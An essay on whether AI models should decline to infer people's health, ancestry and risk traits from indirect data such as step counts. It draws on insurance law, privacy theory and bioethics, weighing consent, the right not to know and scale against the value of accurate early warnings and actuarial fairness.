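# Should AI models refuse to infer health, ancestry and risk traits from indirect data?

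## What it means to infer a personal trait from a proxy

Attribute inference means using data about a person to estimate something they have not disclosed. Suppose a woman who has said nothing about her health gives an AI model a week of step counts from her fitness tracker, and the model estimates her chance of having diabetes. The estimate can be much better than a guess. *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (Wu, Zhu and Xu, 2026) presents StepFM, a model that uses only step counts. It gave a randomly chosen person with diabetes a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it about 85 percent of the time.

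Other models can make estimates of this kind from ordinary posts or photographs, and anyone with a chatbot can ask for one about themselves or someone else. This raises the question of which estimates a model should refuse to give. Refusing here means declining to make an inference that the model is able to make.

The inferred trait, here diabetes, is a predictive attribute, meaning a trait that concerns a person's present or future health, ancestry or risk. Other examples are carrying the gene for an inherited disease and being likely to die early. The step count is a proxy, meaning separate data that is statistically associated with the attribute. A proxy need not cause the attribute or result from it. Diabetes may make people walk less, walking less may contribute to diabetes, and old age contributes to both. A model can use the association without identifying which of these explains it.

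People inferred personal traits from proxies long before AI. British insurers ask applicants about illness in the family, and can use the answers as what *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* (Dixon, Horton and colleagues, 2024) calls "an indirect genetic test". If an applicant's parent has Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, the insurer knows without a laboratory test that the applicant has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation.

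### Disclosure, collection and inference

Someone may have learned that the woman has diabetes in several ways. She may have disclosed it by ticking a box on a form. A company may have collected it, with or without her knowledge, by buying pharmacy records that show her insulin. Inference requires no record of her diabetes. The model estimates whether she has it from other data, which she may have shared willingly.

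An inference can reveal a condition that the person does not know she has, such as diabetes, which often goes undiagnosed for years. It can also be wrong in a way that a disclosure seldom is. For example, a week in bed with flu can produce step counts similar to those of someone with a chronic illness. A wrong inference can still do harm, because other people may act on it. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* (Yanes, Tiller and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of genetic discrimination that covers "real or assumed genetic differences". Under that definition, an insurer that turns away an applicant over a gene she does not have is discriminating against her.

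Most research on AI privacy has focused on leaks rather than attribute inference. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) sort privacy incidents involving large language models partly by the model's role. A model may repeat its training data, find a published detail such as the name of someone's cat in an old web comment, or infer something that no document states. The third role is attribute inference, and they cite research in which models inferred location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. They also classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92 percent dealt with leaks of training data or chat transcripts, and 5.8 percent with attribute inference. The usual protections, such as encryption and deletion, reflect that emphasis. They guard stored records but do little to prevent inference when the input is public or the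 user has pasted it in.

Wu and colleagues describe step data as "inherently privacy-preserving". Step totals do carry less detail than the raw motion signals that other health models use, so the description is fair when applied to data collection. But it is a strange claim about inference, because the paper's main result is that step totals contain information about some twenty illnesses.

### Present illness, future illness and ancestry

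Machine-learning researchers call any estimate of an unknown a "prediction", even when it concerns the present or past. For example, the StepFM paper describes predicting health risks, but its diabetes labels come from health questionnaires in the same US survey that recorded participants' movement. The model therefore estimates whether a person would report having diabetes now, not whether they will develop it.

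A blood test can check a detection within days, but a forecast can only be checked later, and even then not fully. If a model gives a man a 30 percent chance of developing diabetes within ten years, he will either develop it or not, and neither outcome will show that 30 percent was the right figure. Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, trace this difficulty to the statistical idea of a reference class. A probability comes from how often something happens in a group, and every person belongs to many groups. This man may be a fifty-year-old, a night-shift worker and the son of a diabetic mother, and each of those groups has a different rate of diabetes. An analyst can test a set of forecasts against a population, but can't test the forecast for one man on its own.

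Rule-makers have relied heavily on the distinction between present and future disease. The UK's code on genetic testing, a voluntary agreement between the government and the insurers' trade association, lets insurers consider diagnostic results, which confirm or rule out a disease, but not most predictive ones. Dixon and colleagues argue that this distinction is becoming less clear, and cite the gene CYP2C19 as one example. Some variants of the gene make the body less able to activate clopidogrel, a common drug against blood clots. A test for these variants detects a present feature of the patient's enzymes, but the result matters only if a doctor later prescribes such a drug.

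Tests for Alzheimer's disease can also both describe a condition and forecast one. Scans and blood proteins can show early biological signs of the disease years before any symptom. In Penn LDI's *Biomarker Tests and Gaps in Legal Protection* (2026), the bioethicist Emily Largent says that US law gives the least protection to people with a positive result and no symptoms. Disability law generally presumes symptoms, and the federal statute on genetic discrimination covers predictive information but not biomarkers of this sort. Legal protection can therefore depend on whether an estimate describes a condition or forecasts one.

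Forecasts can also draw on several kinds of data. In *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks*, Rensink, Schermer and Bolt (2026) discuss attempts to predict when a carrier of the Huntington's mutation will fall ill. Such a forecast may combine the mutation with brain scans, blood markers and a clinician's assessment, and Rensink and colleagues doubt that a rule written for "genetic" information would clearly cover it.

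Unlike a health or risk inference, assigning someone to an ancestry group makes no claim about present or future illness. Whether the assignment is correct depends partly on who defined the groups. The same person may belong to different groups under a geneticist's clusters, a census form's categories and their family's own account. Ancestry can also serve as a proxy for health, because some inherited conditions, such as sickle cell disease, are more common in some populations than in others. A model that declines to guess whether someone is a carrier of such a condition, but guesses their ancestry, still reveals something about how likely they are to be one.

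### Who asks, about whom, for what purpose and with what consequence

The arithmetic for estimating a personal trait from step counts is the same whoever does it. The dispute depends on who requests the estimate, whom it is about, what it is for and what consequences it has.

In the example of the week of steps, if the woman asks about herself because she is wondering whether to see a doctor, a high estimate will probably lead to a blood test. If her employer asks while deciding whom to promote, he may pass her over because of the same estimate, and she may never learn why. Her brother might ask because he is worried about her, but she has not agreed to it. A researcher who runs the model on thousands of records without names is not asking about anyone in particular.

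Purpose and consequence need separate treatment because data collected for one purpose can have other effects. An insurer might collect step counts to reward exercise with a discount, and then hold a record that counts against the customer at renewal. The consequences can also extend beyond insurance. Penn LDI lists lost jobs and lost apartments among the worries about biomarker results.

These four facts resemble parts of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting, so a patient's diagnosis may go to her doctor but not to her landlord. Mireshghallah and Li list five things these norms specify: the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information and the principles of transmission. The subject and the recipient closely match "about whom" and "who asks".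 Inference fits the rest of the scheme less well because an inferred trait has no obvious sender, as when the woman sent only her step counts and her diabetes was inferred from them.

### Why insurance is the closest precedent

Most organizations that make predictions about people use them for some other purpose, but prediction is central to an insurer's business, which makes money by estimating what each customer will cost and pricing accordingly. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz write in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* that "Insurance companies are in the business of discrimination." They mean sorting customers by risk, which the law expects insurers to do. Lawmakers have therefore spent decades deciding which accurate predictions insurers may use, and showing that a prediction is accurate has never been enough to settle whether it should be allowed.

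A current case involves car insurance rather than genes. California has let car insurers consider marital status since 1996, under rules that allow additional factors if they are substantially related to risk. InsuranceNewsNet's *Could marital status be the next insurance rating factor to fall?* reports that the state's insurance department proposed to forbid this in September 2026. Ricardo Lara, the insurance commissioner, said that prices should depend on "how you drive, not whether you're married". He objects to the kind of fact insurers use, and his objection would hold even if married drivers did crash less.

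The same month, California enacted a law that stops life and disability insurers from denying or limiting coverage because of a genetic test unless they meet specified criteria, according to CalMatters' *AB 1798* (2026).

US rules on which traits insurers may use vary by jurisdiction. Avraham and colleagues read the insurance statutes of all fifty states and Washington, D.C., for nine traits and five lines of insurance. As of 2014, more than half of these jurisdictions had no ban on the use of race in life, health or disability insurance, though the researchers had expected to find bans nearly everywhere. Rules for a single trait can also vary by line of insurance. *Towards a Universal Framework for Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws* points out that US governments prohibit the use of genetic information in health insurance but hardly regulate it in other lines. The fact about the person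 is the same in each line, but the purpose it is used for and what the person stands to lose are different.

Using a proxy may also have side effects. After their trade association issued guidelines in 1987, British life insurers asked applicants whether they had taken an HIV test. Dixon and colleagues recall that people then feared the question alone would discourage testing and so help the virus spread.

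The insurance precedent applies only partly to chatbots. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, and a regulator can examine how it sets its prices. A chatbot doesn't lose money when it infers a trait wrongly, and it often has only the user's account of who is asking and why.

### The vocabulary of insurance

An insurance *pool* is a group of people who all pay in so that the few who suffer a loss can draw money out. Nobody knows which members will fall ill this year, but in a large pool the total cost is fairly predictable. If 900 members cost an average of $100 each a year and another 100 cost an average of $1,100 each, the pool needs $200,000 a year, or $200 per member.

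Each member pays a *premium*, which in practice must also cover the insurer's running costs, though the example leaves these out. *Underwriting* is how the insurer sorts applicants into risk classes and decides what to charge each class or whether to refuse to insure it. An underwriter who can't tell the 900 from the 100 must charge everybody about $200 instead of setting a different price for each group.

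Two principles compete over what the underwriter ought to do. *Actuarial fairness* holds that each person's premium should match their expected cost to the insurer. Baumann and Loi, who trace the idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow, write it as

$$D_i = \mathbb{E}(Y_i)$$

where $D_i$ is the premium of person *i*, $Y_i$ is the sum of that person's claims over the year, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, an average over the ways the year could go, weighted by how likely each one is. In the imaginary pool this gives premiums of $100 and $1,100.

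*Solidarity* is the principle that people with unequal risks should share costs so that all can afford cover. Here all 1,000 people pay $200, so each low-risk member pays $100 more than their expected cost and each high-risk member pays $900 less. A narrower form, "chance solidarity", is the sharing of bad luck among people who face similar risks, and Rensink and colleagues treat it as another name for actuarial fairness.

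*Adverse selection* is the tendency of people who know they are high-risk to buy more insurance than low-risk people do at the same price. It arises when applicants know something about themselves that the insurer does not know or is not allowed to use. If low-risk members leave the $200 pool, the average cost of those who remain rises.

### Three positions

People hold roughly three views on what AI models should do. Some would have models refuse whole categories of inference, such as any estimate of an individual's health or ancestry from indirect data. Others would let models make any inference that is accurate enough, arguing that true estimates are useful and withholding them has drawbacks. A third group would allow the inference but restrict its use, for instance by forbidding insurers or employers to act on it.

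## The case for refusing whole categories of inference

A model that refuses a whole category of inference does so no matter how accurate its estimate would be. It would turn down an employer who pastes in an employee's step counts and asks about diabetes, whether or not the numbers suggested the disease. The case for such a rule rests on consent, the new information that an inference creates, the wish not to know, and scale. These considerations are much stronger when someone asks about another person than when people ask about themselves.

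### People cannot consent to what they cannot foresee

In 2014 Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the UK and Ireland, launched a web app called Radar. For Twitter users who signed up, it scanned the public tweets of everyone they followed and alerted them when someone seemed to be in distress. It did not notify the people whose tweets it scanned. Samaritans said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Within days, petitioners accused the charity of sharing sensitive information about people's mental health, and nine days after the launch Samaritans took the app down permanently.

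In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) use this case to ask what people give up when they publish something. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that people who make a fact public, even by accident, waive their right to privacy over it. By the same logic, they would also waive it over anything others can infer from that fact. Rumbold and Wilson reject this view because people can only waive a right on purpose, just as a driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in the car still owns it.

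In Rumbold and Wilson's main example, an actress named Annabel posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs to research. She doesn't realize that a specialist could use it to identify the rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher does so and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson argue that he violates her right to privacy, because she meant to publish her genetic code but not her diagnosis.

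Sharing data arguably counts as consent to an inference only if the person could roughly foresee it. Solow-Niederman argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) that machine learning makes such foresight impossible, because data that look irrelevant can be revealing.

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people foresee what a language model can infer. They surveyed 240 US adults in June and July 2025, using 32 short synthetic comments in the style of online posts. Each comment allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes: age, place of birth, location, education, income, occupation, relationship status or sex. Each participant read four comments and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely a model was to infer each attribute. An answer of "likely" or "very likely" for the right attribute counted as correct, so random answers would be correct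 40 percent of the time.

The participants were correct 48 percent of the time. Only 8 percent spotted the right attribute in all four comments, and 14 percent missed it in all four. They did best on location, at 67 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent. One commenter wrote that "folks respected me driving them around more", and the model inferred that the commenter was a taxi driver. The researchers found no link between participants' scores and how often they used chatbots.

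Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28 percent of their rewrites worked, compared with 50 percent of ChatGPT's. Many people changed the wording but kept the clue. One participant hid a business degree by replacing "MBA" with "my degree", while another cut a different word, left "MBA" in and failed.

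The 48 percent figure probably overstates participants' ability to recognize what a model can infer. They knew the study was about inference, and this score carried no penalty for rating every attribute as likely. They also flagged many attributes the model could not infer, which suggests that people don't know which details matter, rather than simply being too trusting. The study is only indirect evidence about health, since none of the eight attributes was a health or genetic trait and the comments came from invented people. Still, people who don't notice that a sentence about driving passengers reveals an occupation seem unlikely to realize that a week of step totals could reveal diabetes.

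Even perfect foresight would not fully protect anyone. Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, points out that a model can learn to infer a trait from the minority who disclose it. If a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, the company has millions of examples from which to estimate everyone else's, including users who deliberately left the field blank. Those users cannot withdraw the data that other people supplied. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, discuss the general pattern, in which information that some people share helps others learn personal things about someone else.

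### An inference creates information that nobody disclosed

Privacy rules mostly cover the data that go into an inference. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that European data protection law gives people a say over how organizations collect their data but very little over how they evaluate it. They describe inferences as "economy class" personal data. The woman with the fitness tracker may be able to see and correct her step counts, but she will find it much harder to challenge the conclusion that she is probably diabetic.

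"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a right that would apply to what it calls high-risk inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, as a forecast is, and is used in an important decision. Before an organization used such inferences at scale, it would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

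The employer with the step counts would fail this test even if he could show that his model's estimates are reliable. He would struggle to explain why diabetes bears on a promotion, or why steps that an employee recorded for her own fitness are a fair basis for judging her.

Wachter and Mittelstadt would let an organization make an inference it can justify, and they would apply the duty to justify only to use at scale so that developers can still experiment. The right they propose supports refusal only with a further argument. A hospital that builds a screening tool for diabetes can test it, publish the results and answer complaints. Someone who pastes a colleague's posts into a chatbot and asks what is wrong with her has done none of this, and probably nobody has tested the model on that mixture of evidence. If high-risk inferences need a justification in advance, a model that answers one-off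 requests should refuse to make them by default, because nobody has supplied that justification.

Under Mühlhoff's stricter definition, predicting personal information about people without their knowledge or against their will violates their predictive privacy if the prediction could lead to unequal treatment. This can happen without anyone stealing a record or identifying the person behind an anonymous one. The prediction can be a violation even if it is wrong, and meeting an accuracy threshold does not excuse it.

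Mühlhoff bases this partly on what he calls the prediction gap. Statistics may show that smoking and cancer are correlated in a population. Treating Alice as a likely cancer patient because she smokes is a bet on a single case, and he holds that the population figures do not justify it.

The prediction gap alone is too broad an objection, because it would also rule out ordinary medicine. Doctors apply group results to individuals whenever they prescribe a drug because it helped most people in a trial, and few patients would object. The other parts of the definition are more persuasive. A patient knows her doctor is making this kind of prediction and wants him to, whereas the employee doesn't know about her employer's prediction and stands to lose by it. Predictive privacy therefore gives a good reason to refuse requests to infer other people's traits without their knowledge. Better accuracy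 does not weaken that reason, since a more reliable estimate of the employee's diabetes would make her employer more confident about passing her over.

### The interest in not knowing

People can also have reasons to avoid learning about themselves. *The relative importance of undesirable truths* describes Francis and his son George, who may both have inherited the gene for Huntington's disease. George wants to take a test, but Francis would rather not know. If George tests positive, Francis has the gene too, and George would find it difficult to keep that from his father.

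Defenders of a right not to know argue that a diagnosis can bring distress, stigma and discrimination, and that the patient may gain little if there is no effective treatment. They also appeal to autonomy, arguing that people who direct their own lives should be able to choose what they learn about themselves. *The Right to Know and the Right Not to Know Revisited* bases both rights on an interest in self-development, since some people want to know every risk so that they can manage it, and others prefer to deal with problems as they come. The 1997 European Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine recognizes the wish not to be informed.

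The right may extend to ancestry. *Integrating Genetic Information into the Electronic Health Record* applies it to teenagers whose genetic data show that the man they think of as their biological father is not, which they cannot unlearn once they are told. A model that compares family photographs and comments on the lack of resemblance could raise the same suspicion without a genetic test.

Critics doubt that autonomy can justify a right not to know. *The right not to know and the obligation to know* reports an argument by Harris and Keywood that autonomous decisions require relevant information, so a person can't appeal to autonomy to avoid it. The paper adds that patients in a publicly funded health system who refuse information may become sicker and more expensive to treat, and that if their refusal is unreasonable, they wrong the people who pay. Yet it concludes that a patient who has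 an obligation to know can still have a right not to be told by her doctors. Doctors often can't judge whether a refusal is reasonable, and it isn't their job to enforce all of their patients' moral duties. The bioethicist Berkman, by contrast, would have clinicians return high-value genetic findings by default, without asking whether patients would prefer not to know.

This dispute matters most when an AI model offers an inference the user didn't request. A woman who pastes in her step counts and asks for a training plan has not asked whether she is ill. The case for silence is good if her data point to an untreatable disease, but poor if they point to diabetes, which doctors can treat. Australian privacy rules on contacting a patient's relatives make a similar distinction. According to *Clinicians’ discretion to contact patients’ at‐risk relatives about their genetic risk*, the genetic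 risk must be serious, and telling the relative must be able to lessen or prevent it.

Many of a model's guesses would be too uncertain to count as knowledge. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* suggests that patients might claim a right not to be informed of medical findings that nobody can yet interpret, since there is nothing definite to know. Being told of such findings can still do harm, for example if someone gives up hiking because of a vague worry about their genome. A hint of illness inferred from a week of step counts could have the same effect.

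Refusing a whole category also has a practical benefit, because a refusal given to everyone reveals nothing about any individual. *The right not to know and the obligation to know* points out that a doctor's advice can reveal the diagnosis a patient wanted to avoid learning. Selective refusal has the same problem. If a model reassures people who seem healthy and declines to comment on the rest, anyone who gets a refusal can guess why.

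### One model and millions of askers

Annabel's secret was fairly safe while only specialists could read it in her DNA. Rumbold and Wilson also imagine her meeting Sherlock Holmes at a party, where he deduces the disorder from the stories she tells. Holmes is a problem only for the people he meets, but an AI model with much weaker powers of deduction is a problem for everybody who has ever told a story online, because anyone can use it at any hour.

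Mireshghallah and Li call this the "democratization of surveillance". In their classification of privacy incidents, the typical victim of attribute inference is a bystander, and the person who obtains the result is a malicious user. The bystander may never have used a chatbot, so the privacy settings companies offer their users don't protect her.

The need to hire a specialist used to limit such requests, even without a rule against them. Specialists charge for their work and may lose their license for misusing their expertise, which discourages people who are merely curious or spiteful. A chatbot removes most of these barriers. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by April 2025. If one in 10,000 of them asked about an acquaintance's health in a given week, ChatGPT would receive 80,000 such requests.

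A single developer can refuse all of those requests with one policy. A determined employer could still hire a data analyst or use another model, but refusal would restore some of the effort and expense that used to protect people. But scale also multiplies useful answers, so scale alone doesn't show that refusing does more good than harm.

### Whether genes deserve special protection

A developer might accept some of these arguments but want a narrower rule that covers only genetic traits. Genetic exceptionalism is the view that genetic information needs its own, stricter protection. According to *The law of genetic privacy*, the bioethicist Thomas Murray coined the term while thinking of an earlier debate over whether HIV information was unique. In *Is Genetic Exceptionalism Past Its Sell-By Date?*, Murray traces its origin to a task force on genetic information and insurance that grew out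 of the Human Genome Project.

Supporters point out that DNA contains a great deal of information, stays the same for life and identifies its owner. It also reveals information about relatives and others with a similar geographic ancestry. *Rethinking the ethical principles of genomic medicine services* adds that testing is easy enough to do secretly.

The same paper reports the replies that most genetic risk factors give only a probability of disease, that many diseases do not fit neatly into a genetic category, and that much besides genes shapes who people are. Rothstein, a professor of law and medicine, says separate treatment would require, among other things, a cheap way to separate genetic from other information in health records and a compelling reason to do so. AI inference makes the separation even harder because a model can combine both kinds of data, as in the Huntington's forecasts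 that Rensink and colleagues discuss.

Murray thinks genetic information doesn't differ fundamentally from other information about people, but seems special because they tend to see it as mysterious and powerful. That perception can also support special protection. On an expressive view of discrimination, unequal treatment is wrong partly because of what it conveys about the people it disadvantages. If the public regards genes as the core of a person, and remembers eugenics, then rejecting an applicant for her genes conveys that she is defective, which rejecting her for high cholesterol does not.

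The argument that inferring a trait expresses contempt applies better to decisions about people than to answers to their own questions. An insurer that rejects a woman because she carries a genetic condition may express contempt for her, but a model that tells her how likely she is to be a carrier does not. The argument is stronger for ancestry, because governments have often classified people by descent to deny them rights.

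For AI models, the critics have the better case. Non-genetic traits share most of the features on the supporters' list. For example, a face identifies its owner, and an HIV diagnosis reveals something about a partner. The link between relatives justifies extra care, as George's test shows, but that is a reason to count Francis among the people the inference is about. A rule limited to genes would still let a model guess that someone has HIV or depression.

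### Whether inference is only thinking

People draw conclusions about each other all the time, and it seems odd to call this a rights violation. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows that people on dialysis have kidneys that don't work properly, but Smith does not. Tom learned one fact from Smith and the other from a textbook, and Mainz cannot see how combining them could violate Smith's right to privacy. He also cites Thomson's view that nobody violates a man's privacy simply by knowing something about him.

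Mainz extends the principle to machines with the example of Tim, a data scientist who trains a model on public data and uses it to infer from his neighbor's pickup truck that the neighbor probably votes Republican. Mainz argues that if Rumbold and Wilson were right, and Tim knew that his neighbor wanted to keep his politics private, Tim might have to cover his ears whenever the neighbor talked about his truck.

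Rumbold and Wilson accept part of this argument. They think people have a duty not to try to deduce what they know someone is hiding, but that this duty lapses when they cannot help inferring it. In their example, a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, but anyone who tastes his coq au vin can't help realizing that he didn't.

Mainz is right that a duty not to notice things would be far too demanding. But his principle is a weaker defence of the employer than it may seem, because it covers only information obtained legitimately, and he is willing to concede that much of the personal information behind real inferences was not. He also suggests that Tom would have acted illegitimately if he had asked Smith for the facts while knowing both what they would reveal and that Smith was unaware of it. An employer who hands out free fitness trackers to screen his staff for diabetes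 is doing much the same.

A model that answers the employer also does more than think, because it passes a conclusion about the employee to somebody else. Even if the model is merely the employer's tool, like Tim's computer, and its answer is part of the employer's own thinking, the employer's freedom to draw a conclusion does not oblige anyone to help him reach it. A doctor at a dinner party can decline to diagnose a guest's absent husband without restricting the guest's freedom of thought. Defenders of refusal therefore need only a good reason for the model not to assist, not proof that every inference violates a right.

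### Whether refusal suppresses true statements

Another objection is that refusal keeps people from hearing the truth. Technology Liberation Front's *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy* (2011) makes a legal version of this objection, in reply to a law professor's proposal. It argues that a right to control what others communicate about you is a right to have the government stop them from speaking, so regulating inferences would conflict with the free speech protections of the US First Amendment. The post allows a few exceptions, mostly for extremely sensitive personal information, and illness and genetic risk would be obvious candidates. The First Amendment also restrains governments, so it would not stop a company from deciding what its own model answers.

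The moral version of the complaint does not depend on American law. True information is useful, and withholding it can mean treating adults as though they couldn't cope with it. The better answer for defenders of refusal is that people already accept limits on who may be told true information. For example, a doctor who tells an employer about a patient's diabetes is not excused because the diagnosis is correct. Defenders can also answer that many estimates about individuals are wrong, but this answer gets weaker as models improve.

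This answer does not work when the woman with the fitness tracker asks about herself. Her doctor would be wrong to hide a diagnosis she wanted to hear, and a model that refuses her might delay a blood test she needs. Developers could exempt people's requests about themselves, but a model usually can't check whose data it is given, so the employer could paste in the same numbers and say they are his own.

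## The case for allowing accurate inference

Some people would let a model answer whenever its inference is accurate and lawful. Their position is easy to defend when a woman asks what her own step counts suggest about her health, since an honest estimate might send her to a doctor and harms nobody. But it also covers less sympathetic users, such as a life insurer that wants the same estimate before setting her premium. Wherever the law lets insurers use such information, they would have the model provide it.

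### Equal risks, equal premiums

Insurers have long defended risk pricing on grounds of justice as well as profit. Daniels (1990), in *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic*, examines one version of this argument, which Clifford and Iuculano published in 1987 during the dispute over testing insurance applicants for HIV. They held that insurers should treat people with the same expected loss equally, and that an insurer has a "responsibility" to set premiums that match each policyholder's risk. Frees and Huang, in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, describe fairness in for-profit insurance as customers paying for "their own risk and only their own risk".

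In the imaginary pool of 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk members, the flat premium of $200 moves $90,000 a year from the first group to the second. Defenders of actuarial fairness object that the 900 were never asked whether they agreed to this. If an insurer can tell the groups apart and still charges them the same, it is making healthy people subsidize sick ones.

As Daniels notes, this is an ambitious argument. It would oblige insurers to sort applicants by risk, while a more modest argument would only permit it. It answers the charge that sorting is unfair by claiming that failing to sort is unfair. The same claim applies to AI models. If a model could separate the two groups but refuses to, the 900 keep paying the $200 premium.

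Insurance contracts also require more candor than most sales, in which the parties only have to avoid misrepresenting things. O'Neill (2006) explains in *Genetic Information, Life Insurance, and Social Justice* that an insurance contract is enforceable only if the applicant has disclosed everything relevant. Wilkie, in *Mutuality and solidarity*, says each side must declare all it knows about the risk, and warns that abandoning this duty could greatly damage private insurance. On this view, an applicant who hides a diagnosis has already broken the rules, and a model that infers it from other data only gives the insurer information she was required to disclose.

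### Privacy as concealment

In *An Economic Theory of Privacy*, the legal scholar Richard Posner treats privacy and prying as goods that people pay for. In a passage that Econlib (2005) quotes, he observes that people who want a spouse, a legacy or a business deal often hide facts that would make the other side refuse or demand better terms. He calls this "a species of fraud". Posner doesn't think strangers with no need to know should be able to read anyone's medical history, but he thinks the law should not help people hide theirs from an insurance company.

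The economist George Stigler also wrote about the subject in *An Introduction to Privacy in Economics and Politics* (1980). He and Posner belonged to a school of thought that generally held that more information is better, and that restricting it to protect privacy leads to worse decisions, costlier transactions and more fraud.

Posner's comparison with fraud fits an applicant who injects insulin every morning and ticks "no" beside diabetes. The other members of the pool will pay for her lie, and an inference that exposed it would protect them. The comparison doesn't fit the woman with the fitness tracker, who isn't concealing anything because she has no idea that she may be diabetic. An insurer might still have reasons to charge her more, but preventing fraud isn't one of them. Attribute inference therefore covers far more than the cases of fraud that make Posner's argument attractive.

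Posner's argument also helps only those people asking who stand to bear a cost, such as insurers and perhaps an American employer who pays toward his staff's health coverage. It does not help a colleague who is merely curious. Pomona College's *Posner on privacy*, a set of course notes, records a more basic complaint from students, who felt that Posner treated privacy only as a means to other things and left out the most important part, its value in itself.

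Even if more information is better, letting insurers use it can reduce how much is collected. When British insurers asked about HIV tests, some feared that people would avoid testing, and Daniels shares that fear. Insurers would then know more about the people who had taken tests, while doctors and the public would know less about the epidemic. Klitzman (2018), in *Ethics, Insurance Pricing, Genetics, and Big Data*, reports similar worries about genetic tests. In the United States, no more than 20 percent of people at risk of Huntington's disease had taken the test for it, and he says that fear of stigma and discrimination makes many people wary of genetic testing. Inference from indirect data may have a weaker deterrent effect, because people can decline a blood test more easily than they can avoid leaving traces of their health. But they might still stop wearing fitness trackers or telling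 chatbots about their symptoms.

### Early warning and the cost of silence

The best argument for answering is mainly about how the person at risk could benefit, rather than about insurers. O'Neill imagines a man, Bill, who has a strong genetic disposition to colon cancer and dies at 54. If Bill had known about the disposition, he might have changed his diet or watched his health more carefully. Even if nothing could have saved him, he might have had his children earlier or made different decisions about money.

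O'Neill uses Bill's story to assess a ban on genetic tests. A ban would keep insurers and applicants equally ignorant, so people would still buy life insurance on much the same terms whatever their genes. O'Neill rejects the ban because it would deprive people of information they need to plan their lives, and because anyone who prefers uncertainty can decline the test. A model that refuses to tell Bill about his risk also deprives him of such information, though to a lesser extent.

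Bill could still go to a clinic, but the people who would gain most from an early warning see no reason to go. A woman with undiagnosed diabetes won't book a blood test until she suspects she needs one, and a comment about her step counts might be the first thing to make her suspect it.

Accurate inferences can also bring good news, and banning them can leave cruder ones in their place. Klitzman gives the example of a woman whose family has a history of breast cancer and a mutation in one of the BRCA genes, which greatly raises the risk of the disease. If a test shows that she did not inherit the mutation, her risk is much lower than her family history suggests. Without the test, an insurer that goes by family history could charge her more for a mutation she doesn't carry. O'Neill notes that the British moratorium in force when he wrote allowed people to volunteer a favorable genetic result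 in exchange for better terms. Inference can also benefit the public, since investigators sometimes have to infer people's ancestry to check whether a company discriminates.

A developer that goes by complaints will see the harm from answering much more clearly than the harm from refusing. Someone who spends a week worrying about a false alarm for diabetes, until a blood test comes back clear, may well complain to the developer. But if the model refuses to make the inference for someone who does have diabetes, that person will probably never learn that the model could have detected it.

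### Whether an accurate premium is a fair one

A warning is valuable to Bill, but that doesn't show that his healthier neighbors have a right to cheaper insurance. Daniels distinguishes a descriptive sense of "actuarially fair" from a moral one. The descriptive sense means only that a premium matches the policyholder's risk. To reach the moral sense, defenders must add that people are entitled to profit from any of their individual differences, including how prone they are to disease.

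Strict libertarians accept that premise, and Daniels cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of property rights as one foundation for it. Most other people don't accept it as a general rule. American law forbids employers to reward workers for their race or sex, even where the market would. Societies let talented people earn more, but then tax them to help others. Daniels attributes differences in health risk to a "natural lottery" and argues that justice gives a reason not to make them worse. Illness limits the lives a person can lead, so a society committed to equal opportunity should share the cost of treating it.

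Defenders could limit their argument to risks that people choose, such as smoking. Daniels is wary of this too. He points out that class, education and culture strongly influence who takes such risks, and that genes may help determine which smokers get cancer. He adds that hardly anyone wants to penalize people who play dangerous sports. In any case, a rule about chosen risks would not justify charging someone more because of a gene.

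#### Whose risk the premium measures

The phrase "their own risk" has another problem. Premiums should match that risk "as closely as possible", as Landes (2015) puts it in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, but how closely they match it depends on which facts the insurer chooses to use. According to O'Neill, insurers considered only age, sex and smoking for between 90 and 97 percent of British life policies at the time. Two non-smoking women of 40 would usually have paid the same, even if one was far more likely to die young.

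Suppose the 900 low-risk members of the imaginary pool turn out to be 450 people who cost $50 a year and 450 who cost $150. The $100 premium that seemed to match each member's risk was actually an average, and the lower-cost half was subsidizing the higher-cost half. A better predictor might divide each half again, and the insurer couldn't determine from the numbers alone where to stop.

Daniels considers three rules that actuarial fairness might set. Insurers might have to seek out every relevant fact about risk, which could mean paying for genetic research. They might have to use every fact already available, or they might be free to use whatever facts they find profitable. He finds that insurers follow the last rule, so people benefit from their low risks only when the market happens to reward them, which hardly sounds like a principle of justice. Under this rule, cheap AI inference could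 also change what counts as a fair premium just by making more facts profitable to use.

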